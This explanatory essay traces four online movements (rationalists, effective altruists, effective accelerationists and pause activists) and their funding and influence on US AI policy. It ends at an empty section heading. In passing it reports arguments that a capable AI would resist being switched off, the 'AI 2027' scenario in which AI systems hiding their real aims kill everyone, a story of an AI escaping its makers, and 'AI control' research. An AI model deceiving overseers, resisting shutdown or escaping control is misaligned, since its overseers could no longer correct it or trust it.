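# How internet-born movements gained influence over AI policy

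## The four movements and where they came from

Rationalists, effective altruists, effective accelerationists and pause activists belong to four movements that began with people writing to each other online and now try to shape laws on artificial intelligence (AI). Effective accelerationists want AI to advance as fast as possible, while many people in the other three movements fear that very capable AI could kill everyone. The oldest movement took shape in the 2000s and the youngest in 2023. Their members read many of the same sites and often argue with each other, and outsiders tend to confuse the movements with one another or with the AI industry.

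### Rationalists

Rationalists take their name from an interest in reasoning well, but AI was part of the movement from the start. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000, according to the *Timeline of the rationality community*. He first hoped to speed up the arrival of machines smarter than people, but later came to think they would be dangerous. The institute began to focus on the risks in 2005, according to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis. It is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

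In November 2006 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson started Overcoming Bias, a group blog about errors such as overconfidence and wishful thinking. In 2009 Yudkowsky moved to a new community site, LessWrong, and brought his series of daily essays, "the Sequences", with him. According to the site's own *A Brief History of LessWrong*, the essays drew a large community of readers and writers. Activity fell so far in 2015 and 2016 that some people declared the site dead. In 2017 a team under Oliver Habryka rebuilt it with its first full-time developers.

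Yudkowsky and those who agree with him argue that a highly capable machine could still pursue something no person would choose. Almost any goal would give it reason to gather resources and stop people from switching it off. They conclude that engineers must solve "alignment", the problem of making AI pursue what people intend, before anyone builds a machine that can outwit them, because there may be no second try. Someone who doubts this last point, expecting engineers to find and fix the faults in weaker systems first, can accept the rest of the argument without seeing an emergency.

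By 2024 MIRI had concluded that human extinction was the default result of further AI development, and it shifted its effort from technical research to policy and public persuasion. Yudkowsky went further than most and called for a worldwide ban on advanced AI development backed by military force, Dodds reports in *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future*.

### Effective altruists

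Effective altruism (EA), which tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, began with charity. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, founded Giving What We Can in 2009 for people willing to pledge a substantial part of their income. In its first year 64 people joined and pledged a total of $21 million. Early in 2011 William MacAskill, also an Oxford philosopher, and Ben Todd launched 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good. The two projects needed a common legal body. Seventeen people involved chose the name "Centre for Effective Altruism" in a vote that MacAskill's *The Definition of Effective Altruism* dates to 3 December 2011. The founders had not meant the centre to be public-facing, but the movement came to be named after it. The EA Forum, which opened in 2014 and now runs on LessWrong's software, gave members a place to argue about where money and effort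 should go.

Effective altruists took much of their concern about AI from rationalists, and the two groups had close ties. Nick Bostrom, another Oxford philosopher, contributed to Overcoming Bias in its first days. He also directed the Future of Humanity Institute, where Ord did research and which shared an office with the Centre for Effective Altruism.

The way effective altruists rank causes also led some of them to AI. They consider how much is at stake, how few people already work on the problem and how far extra effort would help. Existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, scores very high on the first two. Suppose a project lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, that equals 8,000 lives saved on average, not counting future generations. But nobody can measure so small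 a change, so the estimate depends on a guess. Partly for that reason, many effective altruists stayed with causes such as malaria, where they can count results, and only part of the movement puts AI near the top.

### Effective accelerationists

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began half as a joke, and its name is a pun on effective altruism. On 31 May and 1 June 2022 three Twitter accounts took credit for inventing a new philosophy, and one of the writers, "swarthy", explained it at length on the newsletter site Substack, according to Know Your Meme's *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)*. On 10 July Beff Jezos, the writer behind another of the three accounts, and a fellow writer called Bayeslord published a second text there, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. Both used pseudonyms, lasting invented names under which a writer can build a reputation. (Forbes identified Jezos in December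 2023 as Guillaume Verdon, an engineer who had worked at Google.)

Jezos and Bayeslord start from physics. They argue that matter tends to arrange itself to capture energy and spread it out, and that life, intelligence and capitalism are increasingly effective ways of doing this. Because nobody can foresee how such a complex system will behave, they think that many competing experiments will find better uses for a new technology than a regulator can, and that heavy regulation eliminates the variety on which progress depends. They conclude that people should help the process along.

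The step from physics to politics is weak. Dodds describes the theory behind the physics as contested, and even if it is right, knowing what tends to happen gives no reason to want it. A reader commented under the post that, by the same reasoning, a doctor might as well leave a cancer untreated because the universe favours the patient's decay. The argument about competition does not depend on the physics, and some supporters accept only that argument. Nick Davidov, an investor, told Dodds that for him e/acc means solving present problems with more progress.

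The founders defined e/acc in opposition to effective altruists and rationalists, whom supporters call "doomers" or "decels", but Bayeslord has said that the movement supports work on making AI reliable. Bayeslord and Jezos reject letting fear decide how fast anyone builds. According to The New Atlantis, they believe that people learn the dangers of a technology only by using it. The passage in the *Notes* that most alarms their opponents is about the far future. Jezos and Bayeslord write that they have "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", so they would accept machines as the successors of human beings.

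The pun draws on an older accelerationism. The British philosopher Nick Land held that people should embrace and speed up capitalism's disruptive force, and Metcalf (2025), in *Trump 2.0 Runs on Tech Accelerationism*, traces a line from Land through e/acc to an anti-democratic politics. The *Notes* credit Land with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence, but they fit the rest of Metcalf's charge less well. Jezos and Bayeslord attack top-down control and Chinese-style surveillance, though they also look forward to "network states" that would compete for members and capital as firms do.

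E/acc was the least organised of the four movements. Malcolm Collins, a campaigner for higher birth rates who was looking for allies, told Dodds that he could find no conferences, meetings or foundations. Supporters had memes, blog posts and live audio discussions on Twitter. They also had a San Francisco club night in November 2023, which Verdon's company Extropic co-sponsored.

### Pause activists

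In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The companies did not pause. That May, Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht, taking the name from the letter. According to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026), the institute is now PauseAI's largest single funder.

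Volunteers signed up on the chat service Discord for a protest outside a Microsoft office in Brussels on 23 May. In its announcement of the protest, PauseAI (2023) argued that companies in a race would not stop on their own and that no country wanted to stop first, so it asked governments to hold a summit and impose a pause together. The group now has a presence in more than fifteen countries and wants a binding international treaty (da Rui and Fournes, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*). PauseAI US, led by Holly Elmore, is a separate organisation.

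Stop AI grew out of a dispute over tactics. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter wanted PauseAI to break the law through civil disobedience. Elmore told Goldman that she threw them out, and they founded Stop AI in 2024. Stop AI demands a permanent ban on AI smarter than people, whereas PauseAI would allow development to resume once it is safe. Stop AI says it removed both founders in 2025. ControlAI, which also dates from 2023, shares many of PauseAI's concerns but holds no demonstrations. It runs advertising campaigns and lobbies legislators, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*.

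Several leading pause activists came out of the older movements and now criticise them as too cautious. People in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent harm from advanced AI, had usually worked alongside companies and think tanks. They also feared that street campaigning would damage their credibility, as UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) describes. Elmore was an EA organiser for a decade, first at Harvard. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, she accuses EA of protecting its access to AI companies. She writes that its members stayed away from her protests and then cited the small turnout as a reason to dismiss the idea. When the researcher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety work, for the AI company Anthropic, she posted one word, "Sellout". *The moral critic of the AI industry* opens with this episode.

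Readers of Elmore's post offered a less hostile explanation, that reasonable people can differ over how likely catastrophe is, how much safety work they can do inside a company, and whether a protest movement would persuade anyone. Another reader pointed out that PauseAI US had ranked very well the year before in a poll of Forum users on where to donate. Elmore's own replies suggest she thinks many younger and less involved members like the idea of a pause, and that the resistance comes from the professional core in the San Francisco Bay Area. The break is therefore mainly between activists and the people who hold EA's jobs and grants. It is far from complete, since da Rui and Fournes made their 2026 appeal for funds on LessWrong.

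### Companies, investors and rival critics

Outsiders most often confuse these movements with AI companies. Anthropic employs people from EA circles and supports some rules on frontier AI, the most capable current general-purpose systems. It also builds and sells such systems, which pause activists want to stop. A company has investors, customers and lobbyists, and its position on a bill can follow from its business interests, whatever ties its staff have to these movements.

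The same caution applies to venture capital firms. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the firm Andreessen Horowitz, put "e/acc" in his Twitter profile and praised acceleration in an October 2023 manifesto. Hausenloy (2025) uses "accelerationists" for a bloc of investors and technology companies, including Meta and Nvidia. Most of these firms had reasons to oppose regulation long before e/acc existed, so the label describes what they want from government but doesn't show where they got the idea. Hausenloy also distinguishes this bloc from national security hawks, who care most about staying ahead of China and some of whom favour strict controls.

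Researchers in AI ethics study harms that AI systems already cause, such as algorithmic discrimination and environmental damage. Many of them reject both sides of the argument about extinction. Timnit Gebru, one of the best known, called e/acc's founders "absolutely bonkers". Émile Torres, a philosopher and former rationalist, told Dodds that effective altruists and accelerationists are having "a family dispute" in which nobody asks the ethicists' questions. The camps overlap slightly, though. Torres, a fierce critic of EA, publicly supported Stop AI.

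Popular opposition to data centres, which house the computers AI runs on, has other causes. Residents object to higher electricity bills, strain on land and water, and large technology companies in general. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, distinguishes "AI Populists", who think the problem is who controls the technology, from "MAGA Populists", the part of President Trump's base that distrusts the industry. According to Hausenloy, some religious conservatives also object to building "machine gods". Pause activists could gain supporters from this opposition, but da Rui and Fournes want a movement that focuses only on catastrophic risk, and they warn against allies who might turn to violence.

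### The American institutions involved

Much of the contest takes place in the United States, where most of the leading AI companies have their headquarters. A bill becomes federal law when both chambers of Congress, the House of Representatives and the Senate, pass it and the president signs it. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, a delaying tactic, so a minority can block them. Presidents can also act alone by issuing executive orders to federal agencies, but the next president can cancel them.

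Each state makes its own laws, which its governor can usually veto. California matters most for AI because so many AI companies have offices there. The division of power between the states and the federal government explains the fight over preemption, in which a federal law or order overrides or bars state laws on the same matter. A company that dislikes a California rule can try to defeat it in the state or persuade the federal government to override it, along with similar rules in other states.

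Every two years, voters elect the whole House and about a third of the Senate. Parties choose their candidates in primary elections, where turnout is low and outside money has a lot of influence. The law limits what a donor may give to a candidate's campaign, but a super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with candidates. It must report its donors and its independent expenditures (money spent for or against a candidate) to the Federal Election Commission. Some nonprofits do not have to name their donors, and their political spending is known as dark money. Such a nonprofit can give to a super PAC, which discloses the nonprofit's name but not the original donor's. One donor may also support both parties through separate committees. Gage maps two rival networks that each run one committee for Democrats and another for Republicans, under names such as Think Big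 and Defending Our Values that don't indicate a connection to AI.

### From a post to a law

Da Rui and Fournes report that in February 2026 Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, told PauseAI's organisers that she agreed with them but needed more public support. The account comes from a fundraising appeal, and one legislator's remark proves little, but it shows how an argument can win agreement without changing policy. An idea that starts online can gain influence in six ways, each with its own test.

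| Step | What a movement does | What counts as influence |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | Gets posts and manifestos in front of officials | An official adopts the argument, the wording or the proposal; page views and followers do not count |
| Money | Pays for research, advocacy and staff | The money sustains policy work that would otherwise stop or never start |
| Jobs | Helps members into government, legislative offices and advisory bodies | A member has a say over AI policy and uses it to further the movement's aims |
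| Bills | Drafts, amends or fights legislation | Its text survives into law, or its opposition weakens or kills a bill |
| Elections | Campaigns and spends for or against candidates | A result changes, or legislators vote differently for fear of the next election |
| Protest | Demonstrates, circulates open letters and meets legislators | Officials or companies make a decision or a commitment in response |

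Movements can start at any of these steps and skip others. A protest may attract readers, and a donor may pay for a job before anyone has written a bill. The tests are hardest to apply when a movement and a rich company want the same thing. If Congress drops a rule that both e/acc writers and venture capital firms opposed, the firms' lobbyists might have achieved this without the writers. The same doubt applies to a safety law that both Anthropic and effective altruists support.

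## How forum posts and manifestos reached officials

Arguments that start on a forum usually reach officials in stages. Someone publishes a long post, and readers criticize it in the comments. Regular readers adopt its terms and soon use them without explanation. A newsletter, podcast or book then brings a shorter version to people who don't visit the forum, including a few who work in government. Most posts never get past the early stages, though writers with money or a large following often skip them.

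### What each site rewards

On LessWrong, readers vote on posts, and the votes of established members count for more. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, earned 170 points there for *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do intellectual work at least as well as people. Greenblatt estimated that the length of the coding tasks AI models could complete had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024, and concluded that progress had sped up, but not by much. The site linked the post to a betting market on whether it would rank among the year's top fifty. On both LessWrong and the EA Forum, writers gain standing by attaching numbers to their beliefs and by saying when those numbers change.

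Slogans and ridicule do well on X, formerly Twitter. Beff Jezos told followers that "degrowth is death", and he admits his first announcement of e/acc was a bit of a "shitpost", a deliberately silly provocation. The New Atlantis names several investors and founders who backed the movement, some of them only by adding "e/acc" to their display names. One was Jim O'Neill, who became deputy secretary of health in 2025. Caveats did not spread as easily. Bayeslord's statement that e/acc welcomed work on alignment ended with a wish for the "apocalyptoids" to lose.

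Ridicule also did e/acc some harm. In a live discussion on Twitter in March 2023, the musician Grimes told e/acc's founders that they were scaring people at nonprofits into lobbying for regulation, and that "powerful people are watching this". That December, within nineteen months of the slogan's appearance, President Biden's commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, rejected it at a defence conference, saying that the country could not embrace "effective acceleration" with AI.

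### "Situational Awareness"

Leopold Aschenbrenner learned his ideas about AI among effective altruists. He co-founded the EA group at Columbia University, worked at a charitable fund alongside MacAskill, and then joined an OpenAI team that studied how to control AI far smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, officially for leaking internal information. He says the real reason was a memo in which he criticised the company's security. That June he published a 165-page essay on his own website, accompanied by a four-hour interview on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Goldman (2025) gives a detailed account in a Fortune profile.

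The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's seminar page *Situational Awareness* (2024) summarizes the forecast in Aschenbrenner's essay. The computing power that goes into the best models grows about threefold each year, and better algorithms add a similar gain. Multiplied together, these make a tenfold gain every year, or ten-thousandfold over four years. Aschenbrenner expected further gains from turning chatbots into agents that carry out tasks. He argued that in the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4, models had gone from roughly the level of a preschooler to that of a bright high-school student, and that another jump of that size made AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible".

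The whole argument depends on AI ability continuing to rise with computing power as it has before. In *AI Timelines and National Security*, written for the national security site Lawfare, Kannegieter (2024) replied that this and other assumptions needed much closer scrutiny.

The forecast mattered in Washington because it led Aschenbrenner to expect the US government to take control of AGI development by 2028, and to want the country to step up its efforts to beat China. AI safety researchers use "situational awareness" for a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, which they regard as a danger. In his title, Aschenbrenner used the term for a government's understanding of what was coming.

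Goldman reports that policymakers and national security officials passed the essay around, though she doesn't name them. Its best-known reader, Ivanka Trump, held no office. She shared it on X on 25 September 2024, while her father was running for president. Inside the Machine's *Panda vs. Eagle* responded that week by arguing for cooperation with China instead.

On 19 November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a bipartisan body that advises Congress, sent legislators its annual report. Its top recommendation was that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first (USCC, *2024 Executive Summary*, 2024). Two commissioners were still making the case to Axios (2025) the following February. Aschenbrenner had proposed much the same thing five months before the report, but the timing does not show that the commissioners took the idea from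 him. Washington was already moving in that direction. In May 2024, a month before his essay, a think tank started by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt had published a plan for winning a technology race. A contributor to the EA Forum compared the plan with Aschenbrenner's essay in *Eric Schmidt's blueprint for US technology strategy* and concluded that Aschenbrenner was probably influential, but that mainstream policy discussion was moving in a similar direction without him.

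Later writers treated these events as one story. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, has links to the commission's report, Ivanka Trump's post and the essay on the same page. (Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any person.)

Many people in AI safety saw the essay as a betrayal. They had wanted caution, and Aschenbrenner had used their forecasts to argue for a race while starting a hedge fund that would profit if he was right. The fund held more than $1.5 billion by October 2025. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a critique on the EA Forum, argues that describing AI as a contest between nations makes the contest more likely. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who overlapped with Aschenbrenner at OpenAI, told Goldman that people who want to accelerate at all costs would use the essay whether or not Aschenbrenner agreed with them.

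### "AI 2027"

The forecast that reached the vice president began as a forum post. In August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, published a story on LessWrong called "What 2026 Looks Like", which described the coming years of AI one at a time. On 3 April 2025 he and four co-authors, including Scott Alexander, whose blog rationalists had read for more than a decade, published a longer forecast, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). They say they wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. They also drew on wargames, expert comments and trends in the data.

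In the story, AI takes over the work of AI research during 2027 and improves rapidly, while the United States and China each fear falling behind. In one ending, the companies keep racing, and AI systems that were hiding their real aims kill everyone. In the other, the leading American company slows down and regains control, although Eli Lifland, one of the co-authors, concedes that a few people may end up with a great deal of power. Lifland and his co-authors presented the story as a prediction and said they were recommending nothing.

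A New York Times podcast took the story beyond the movement. On 15 May, Douthat (2025) interviewed Kokotajlo in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*. Six days later, Vice President J. D. Vance appeared on the same podcast. RealClearReligion's *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (2025) lists deportations, tariffs and religion as the topics, but they also discussed AI. Vance said he had read Kokotajlo's paper, though he had not listened to the interview with him. Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be slipping out of control. Vance answered that he didn't know, because China might not pause as well.

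The vice president's own statement is the clearest evidence that a senior official read any of the documents. It is much weaker evidence of influence, since he adopted none of the paper's proposals or phrases. Sympathetic readers disagreed about it from the start. Some were pleased that a vice president would discuss a pause at all, while others noticed that he had used the standard argument against one.

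The authors have changed their forecasts several times since, and newspapers have often misreported the changes. Much of the confusion comes from mixing up two numbers. The mode is the single most likely year. The median is the date by which the authors think there is a 50% chance that the event has happened, and it falls later when they also allow for a long delay. In April 2025 their most likely year for AGI was 2027, but Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's 2031. By January 2026 Kokotajlo had moved to the end of 2030 and Lifland to 2035. Several newspapers compared the old mode with the new median, which made the delay look longer than it was, as the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* complains. (The project is the authors' organisation.)

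The forecasts then moved earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo brought his median for AI that can replace a company's programmers forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. A larger shift came on 10 November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. Their main reason was an estimate by the testing organisation METR that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, largely because of AI. They calculated that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the original story. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had given such a speed-up under a 4% chance.

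An official who remembers only the title has roughly the right idea of what the authors now believe but doesn't know how unsure they have been. Lifland said on AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026), that the name had made people focus on the date more than the authors had expected. In July 2026 the group published a sequel, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), which, unlike the first, makes a recommendation. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence until 2040.

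### The "Techno-Optimist Manifesto"

Marc Andreessen already had a large audience and a venture capital firm when he published his manifesto on 16 October 2023, so he did not need a forum. He acknowledged that e/acc had influenced him. He declared a belief in accelerationism, which he defined as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development", and credited Nick Land with the term "techno-capital machine", which refers to technology and markets working together. He listed "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "trust and safety" among his enemies, and called deaths that AI could have prevented a form of murder.

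The manifesto closes with a list of about fifty "patron saints" whose work Andreessen, one of the most powerful investors in the United States, recommends in place of citations. The list includes the pseudonymous accounts @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord alongside Ada Lovelace and Adam Smith. The two writers behind those accounts were unknown when they explained their philosophy on Substack fifteen months earlier.

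It is harder to show that the manifesto persuaded anyone in government. Goldman (2025) writes in *Trump's AI agenda hands Silicon Valley the win* that the manifesto's worldview had almost entirely displaced the people who worked on AI ethics and safety under Biden. Metcalf likewise sees accelerationism as the bond between the technology billionaires and President Trump, who he notes has reportedly never used a computer. Both describe a shared outlook, which people can have without reading the same text. Andreessen also had more direct ways to reach the White House, whose senior adviser on AI policy, Sriram Krishnan, came from his firm.

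The political scientist Henry Farrell argues in *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*, published in his newsletter Programmable Mutter, that e/acc and speculation about AGI helped inspire the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's effort to cut the federal workforce and hand work to AI. But he thinks the administration had several other reasons for the cuts. He writes that he would be startled to learn that Russell Vought, the president's budget director, reads online manifestos.

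### A book for the general public

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president Nate Soares, came out in September 2025 and was aimed at voters as well as officials. Yudkowsky had been making its argument online for two decades, in essays written for patient readers. For the book, he and Soares reduced it to parables, a short story about an AI that escapes its makers, and a title that states the conclusion. They also demanded that governments agree to halt the AI race and that nobody be allowed to run more than eight of 2024's best AI chips without international monitoring.

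Yudkowsky and Soares's book became a New York Times bestseller. Its endorsers included Ben Bernanke, a former head of the Federal Reserve, and Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre. Their support helped Yudkowsky and Soares look respectable, but both men had left government and could not act on the advice. Aschenbrenner's argument found supporters in Washington more quickly, probably in large part because his plan offered officials money, authority and a rival to beat, while Yudkowsky and Soares asked them to give something up.

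### The Paris speech and the AI Action Plan

Vance spoke at an international AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, three months before he talked to Douthat. Mannes, a student of the vice presidency, notes in *The Veep Speaks AI, but to whom?* that audiences assume a vice president speaks for the president. Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future. He also warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry, and Fortune (2025) led its report with that warning.

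E/acc supporters could have written much of Vance's speech, but the resemblance is little evidence that they influenced it. Vance suggested that when a dominant company asks for safety rules, officials should check whether the rules mainly protect the company from competitors. Andreessen had made the same point in a June 2023 essay, but economists had been making it about other industries for decades, and Vance had worked in venture capital. Vance also promised that AI would not replace workers, which is hard to reconcile with a movement whose founders would accept machines as humanity's successors. In *Emergency blog post*, his reaction to the speech, former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage wrote that its main themes were roughly what people had expected.

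The White House published America's AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. The All-In podcast co-hosted the launch, and one of its presenters, David Sacks, was also Trump's adviser on AI. The podcast's role suggested that online media had influence over policy, but the plan's wording does not show that its drafters had read Jezos or Andreessen. Its first part is titled "Accelerate AI Innovation", and it later states that the country needs to "Build, Baby, Build!" However, "accelerate" is an ordinary word in government documents, and the second phrase adapts a Republican slogan about oil drilling.

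More distinctive wording came from the other side. The drafters asked for research on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and on "AI control". Greenblatt and his colleagues at Redwood had established the second term in a 2023 paper, using it for methods that keep a model from doing harm even if it is trying to. The drafters may have meant something looser, since the reason they gave was that the armed forces cannot rely on systems that behave unpredictably. But at least one of them knew the debate well. Dean Ball, who wrote a newsletter on AI policy before he joined the White House, told the podcaster Wiblin that some form of superintelligence would very likely arrive within twenty years.

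The administration later adopted a much better-known term with its "super intelligence" executive order of 29 September 2026 (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Within a week, Trump had announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Bostrom had popularized the word with a 2014 book about the dangers of superintelligence. At the September event, Vance still advocated working with AI companies instead of regulating them, so the government had adopted the movement's word but not its main demand.

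### The charge of a closed literature

Some scholars object to how these communities produce ideas. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres made one such objection in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. They coined "TESCREAL", an acronym for seven overlapping ideologies: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that these ideologies share members, funders and a vision of a radically improved humanity that goes back to twentieth-century eugenicists. They think this vision drives the pursuit of AGI, among both those who fear it and those who welcome it. They want engineers to build systems for defined purposes, which people can test properly.

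Ozy Brennan, a writer with ties to effective altruism, replied in the magazine *Asterisk* that the label lumps together people who disagree about almost everything that matters in practice. The objection is strong on policy, because pause activists and e/acc supporters want opposite laws. The history of an idea also cannot show whether it is true. Gebru and Torres have a stronger case about the overlap in people and money, which gives officials reason to ask whether experts who agree reached their views independently.

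In the same issue, Shazeda Ahmed and four co-authors studied the AI safety community's forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions, and concluded that these sustain one another. Newcomers absorb the community's assumptions, then produce work that other members read, reward and cite, often with no review by outsiders.

"AI 2027" grew out of a forum post. Its authors are professional forecasters, and they offered thousands of dollars in prizes for rival scenarios. The podcast on which Lifland, one of the authors, discussed its reception receives money from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. But the community did find mistakes in it. In June 2025, a pseudonymous critic called titotal published a detailed critique of its forecasting model. The authors corrected parts of the model and admitted that a graph they had posted on Twitter did not show how it typically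 behaved. Lifland also credits Peter Johnson, who had spotted problems earlier, but he rejected titotal's broader argument that forecasts of this kind have little value.

Members of the community therefore quickly repaired the model, but the dispute over whether to trust such models at all made no progress. Outsiders such as Kannegieter joined in only after a document was already circulating in Washington. The prizes did not change much either. Lifland told AXRP that the alternative scenarios people submitted were less exciting than he and his co-authors had hoped.

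## Where the money came from

Posting an argument online is free, but turning it into research, briefings and draft laws takes paid staff. The four movements had very different donors. Several of those donors also owned shares in AI companies, which their critics have emphasized.

### Two investors and the rationalists

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, was the rationalists' first large donor. In 2006 he offered $100,000 to match other people's gifts to Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, and his total donations later passed $1 million. At the institute's 2010 conference he met the founders of DeepMind, and he became one of their first investors. He therefore helped fund both warnings about AI and a company that built it. He later turned against the people who want to stop AI.

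Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, read Yudkowsky's essays in 2009, sought him out and has funded work on AI risk ever since. He also invested in DeepMind, and in 2021 he led Anthropic's first large funding round. Since 2019 he has given mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). According to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), a panel of recommenders and Tallinn himself estimate how much good extra money would do at each organisation, and the fund works out the grants from those numbers. A tally on the EA Forum, *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), put AI's share of that year's $34 million at 86%.

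Rationalists now hand out money as well as receive it. In July 2026 Oliver Habryka, who had rebuilt LessWrong, announced a similar scheme called Lightcone Commons. Its evaluators include Yudkowsky, Soares and Scott Alexander, and it expects to grant about $45 million in its first round, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). (Manifund is a website where people raise money for such projects in public.)

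### From GiveWell to Coefficient Giving

Effective altruists found their main donors through charity research. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell in 2007 to recommend charities based on evidence of what they achieve. In 2011 Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna started a foundation, Good Ventures, to give away their fortune. Tuna told Stanford PACS (2026), a university centre that studies philanthropy, that they chose not to hire their own foundation staff. Instead, they set up a separate project with GiveWell, whose research other donors could also use. The project was first called GiveWell Labs, then Open Philanthropy, and was renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025.

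*Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, joined the project to research global health and was at first a bit sceptical of the interest in AI. The argument that won was that AI was unlikely to transform the world but would matter enormously if it did. In his *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger explains that the organisation's new name reflects a wider group of donors. It directed more than $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, including over $200 million from people other than Moskovitz and Tuna.

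Open Philanthropy's first very large grant for AI policy created a think tank, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. CSET received $55 million ahead of its launch in 2019 and $42 million more in 2021. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, later worked in the Biden White House and then became head of RAND, a much older research organisation that advises the government. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) reports that RAND received $15.5 million from Open Philanthropy in spring 2023, to spend at Matheny's discretion.

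### The FTX collapse

For most of 2022, effective altruists expected a second fortune to fund their causes. MacAskill had persuaded Sam Bankman-Fried, then a student, to earn a lot of money so he could give it away, and Bankman-Fried later founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In February 2022 he launched the FTX Future Fund, which planned to give at least $100 million that year and had AI among its priorities. By September it had committed about $160 million.

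On 10 November the fund's staff resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Bankman-Fried had taken his customers' deposits and is now serving 25 years for fraud. People who had left jobs on the promise of a grant lost their income, and some who had already been paid faced demands to return the money. Effective Ventures, the legal parent of the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed to return nearly $27 million.

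In *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), an animal welfare charity director said effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. In AI safety, they had little choice but to do so, since about 70% of the roughly $570 million in Manifund's estimates for 2025 came through Coefficient. Coefficient's share should fall to a little over half in 2026, when the total should exceed $1.8 billion. Both totals count some money twice because funders give to one another.

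### Anthropic's founders and staff

Anthropic could soon produce far more money than FTX promised. Investors valued the company at $1.5 trillion when it first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at that price. Pollard reports that the company also matches its employees' gifts of shares. Weinberg describes what this costs other investors in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*.

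Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027, so most of this wealth came too late to pay for the policy fights of 2023 to 2026. Berger told Smith that the fortunes made at Anthropic and OpenAI could add about $40 billion a year to American giving if their owners spent a tenth of the assets each year. Nobody knows how much will go to AI policy, and global health and animal welfare charities are also preparing for the money.

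### Investors as accelerationist donors

E/acc never had a donor like Moskovitz, and its supporters raised money mostly as founders do, from investors who expected a return. Verdon's company Extropic raised $14.1 million in December 2023 to develop computer chips. The political money came from venture capital firms that adopted the cause. That month Ben Horowitz, Andreessen's business partner, announced that their firm would support candidates who favoured an optimistic, technology-driven future and oppose those who did not. The firm employs its own lobbyists and later put money into super PACs.

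Alliance for the Future came closest to being an e/acc think tank. Brian Chau, a writer and podcaster, launched it in Washington in 2024 to argue against AI regulation. It did not have to name its donors. Accelerationist money hardly appears in grant databases, though some appears in lobbying disclosures and election filings.

### Small grants for pause activists

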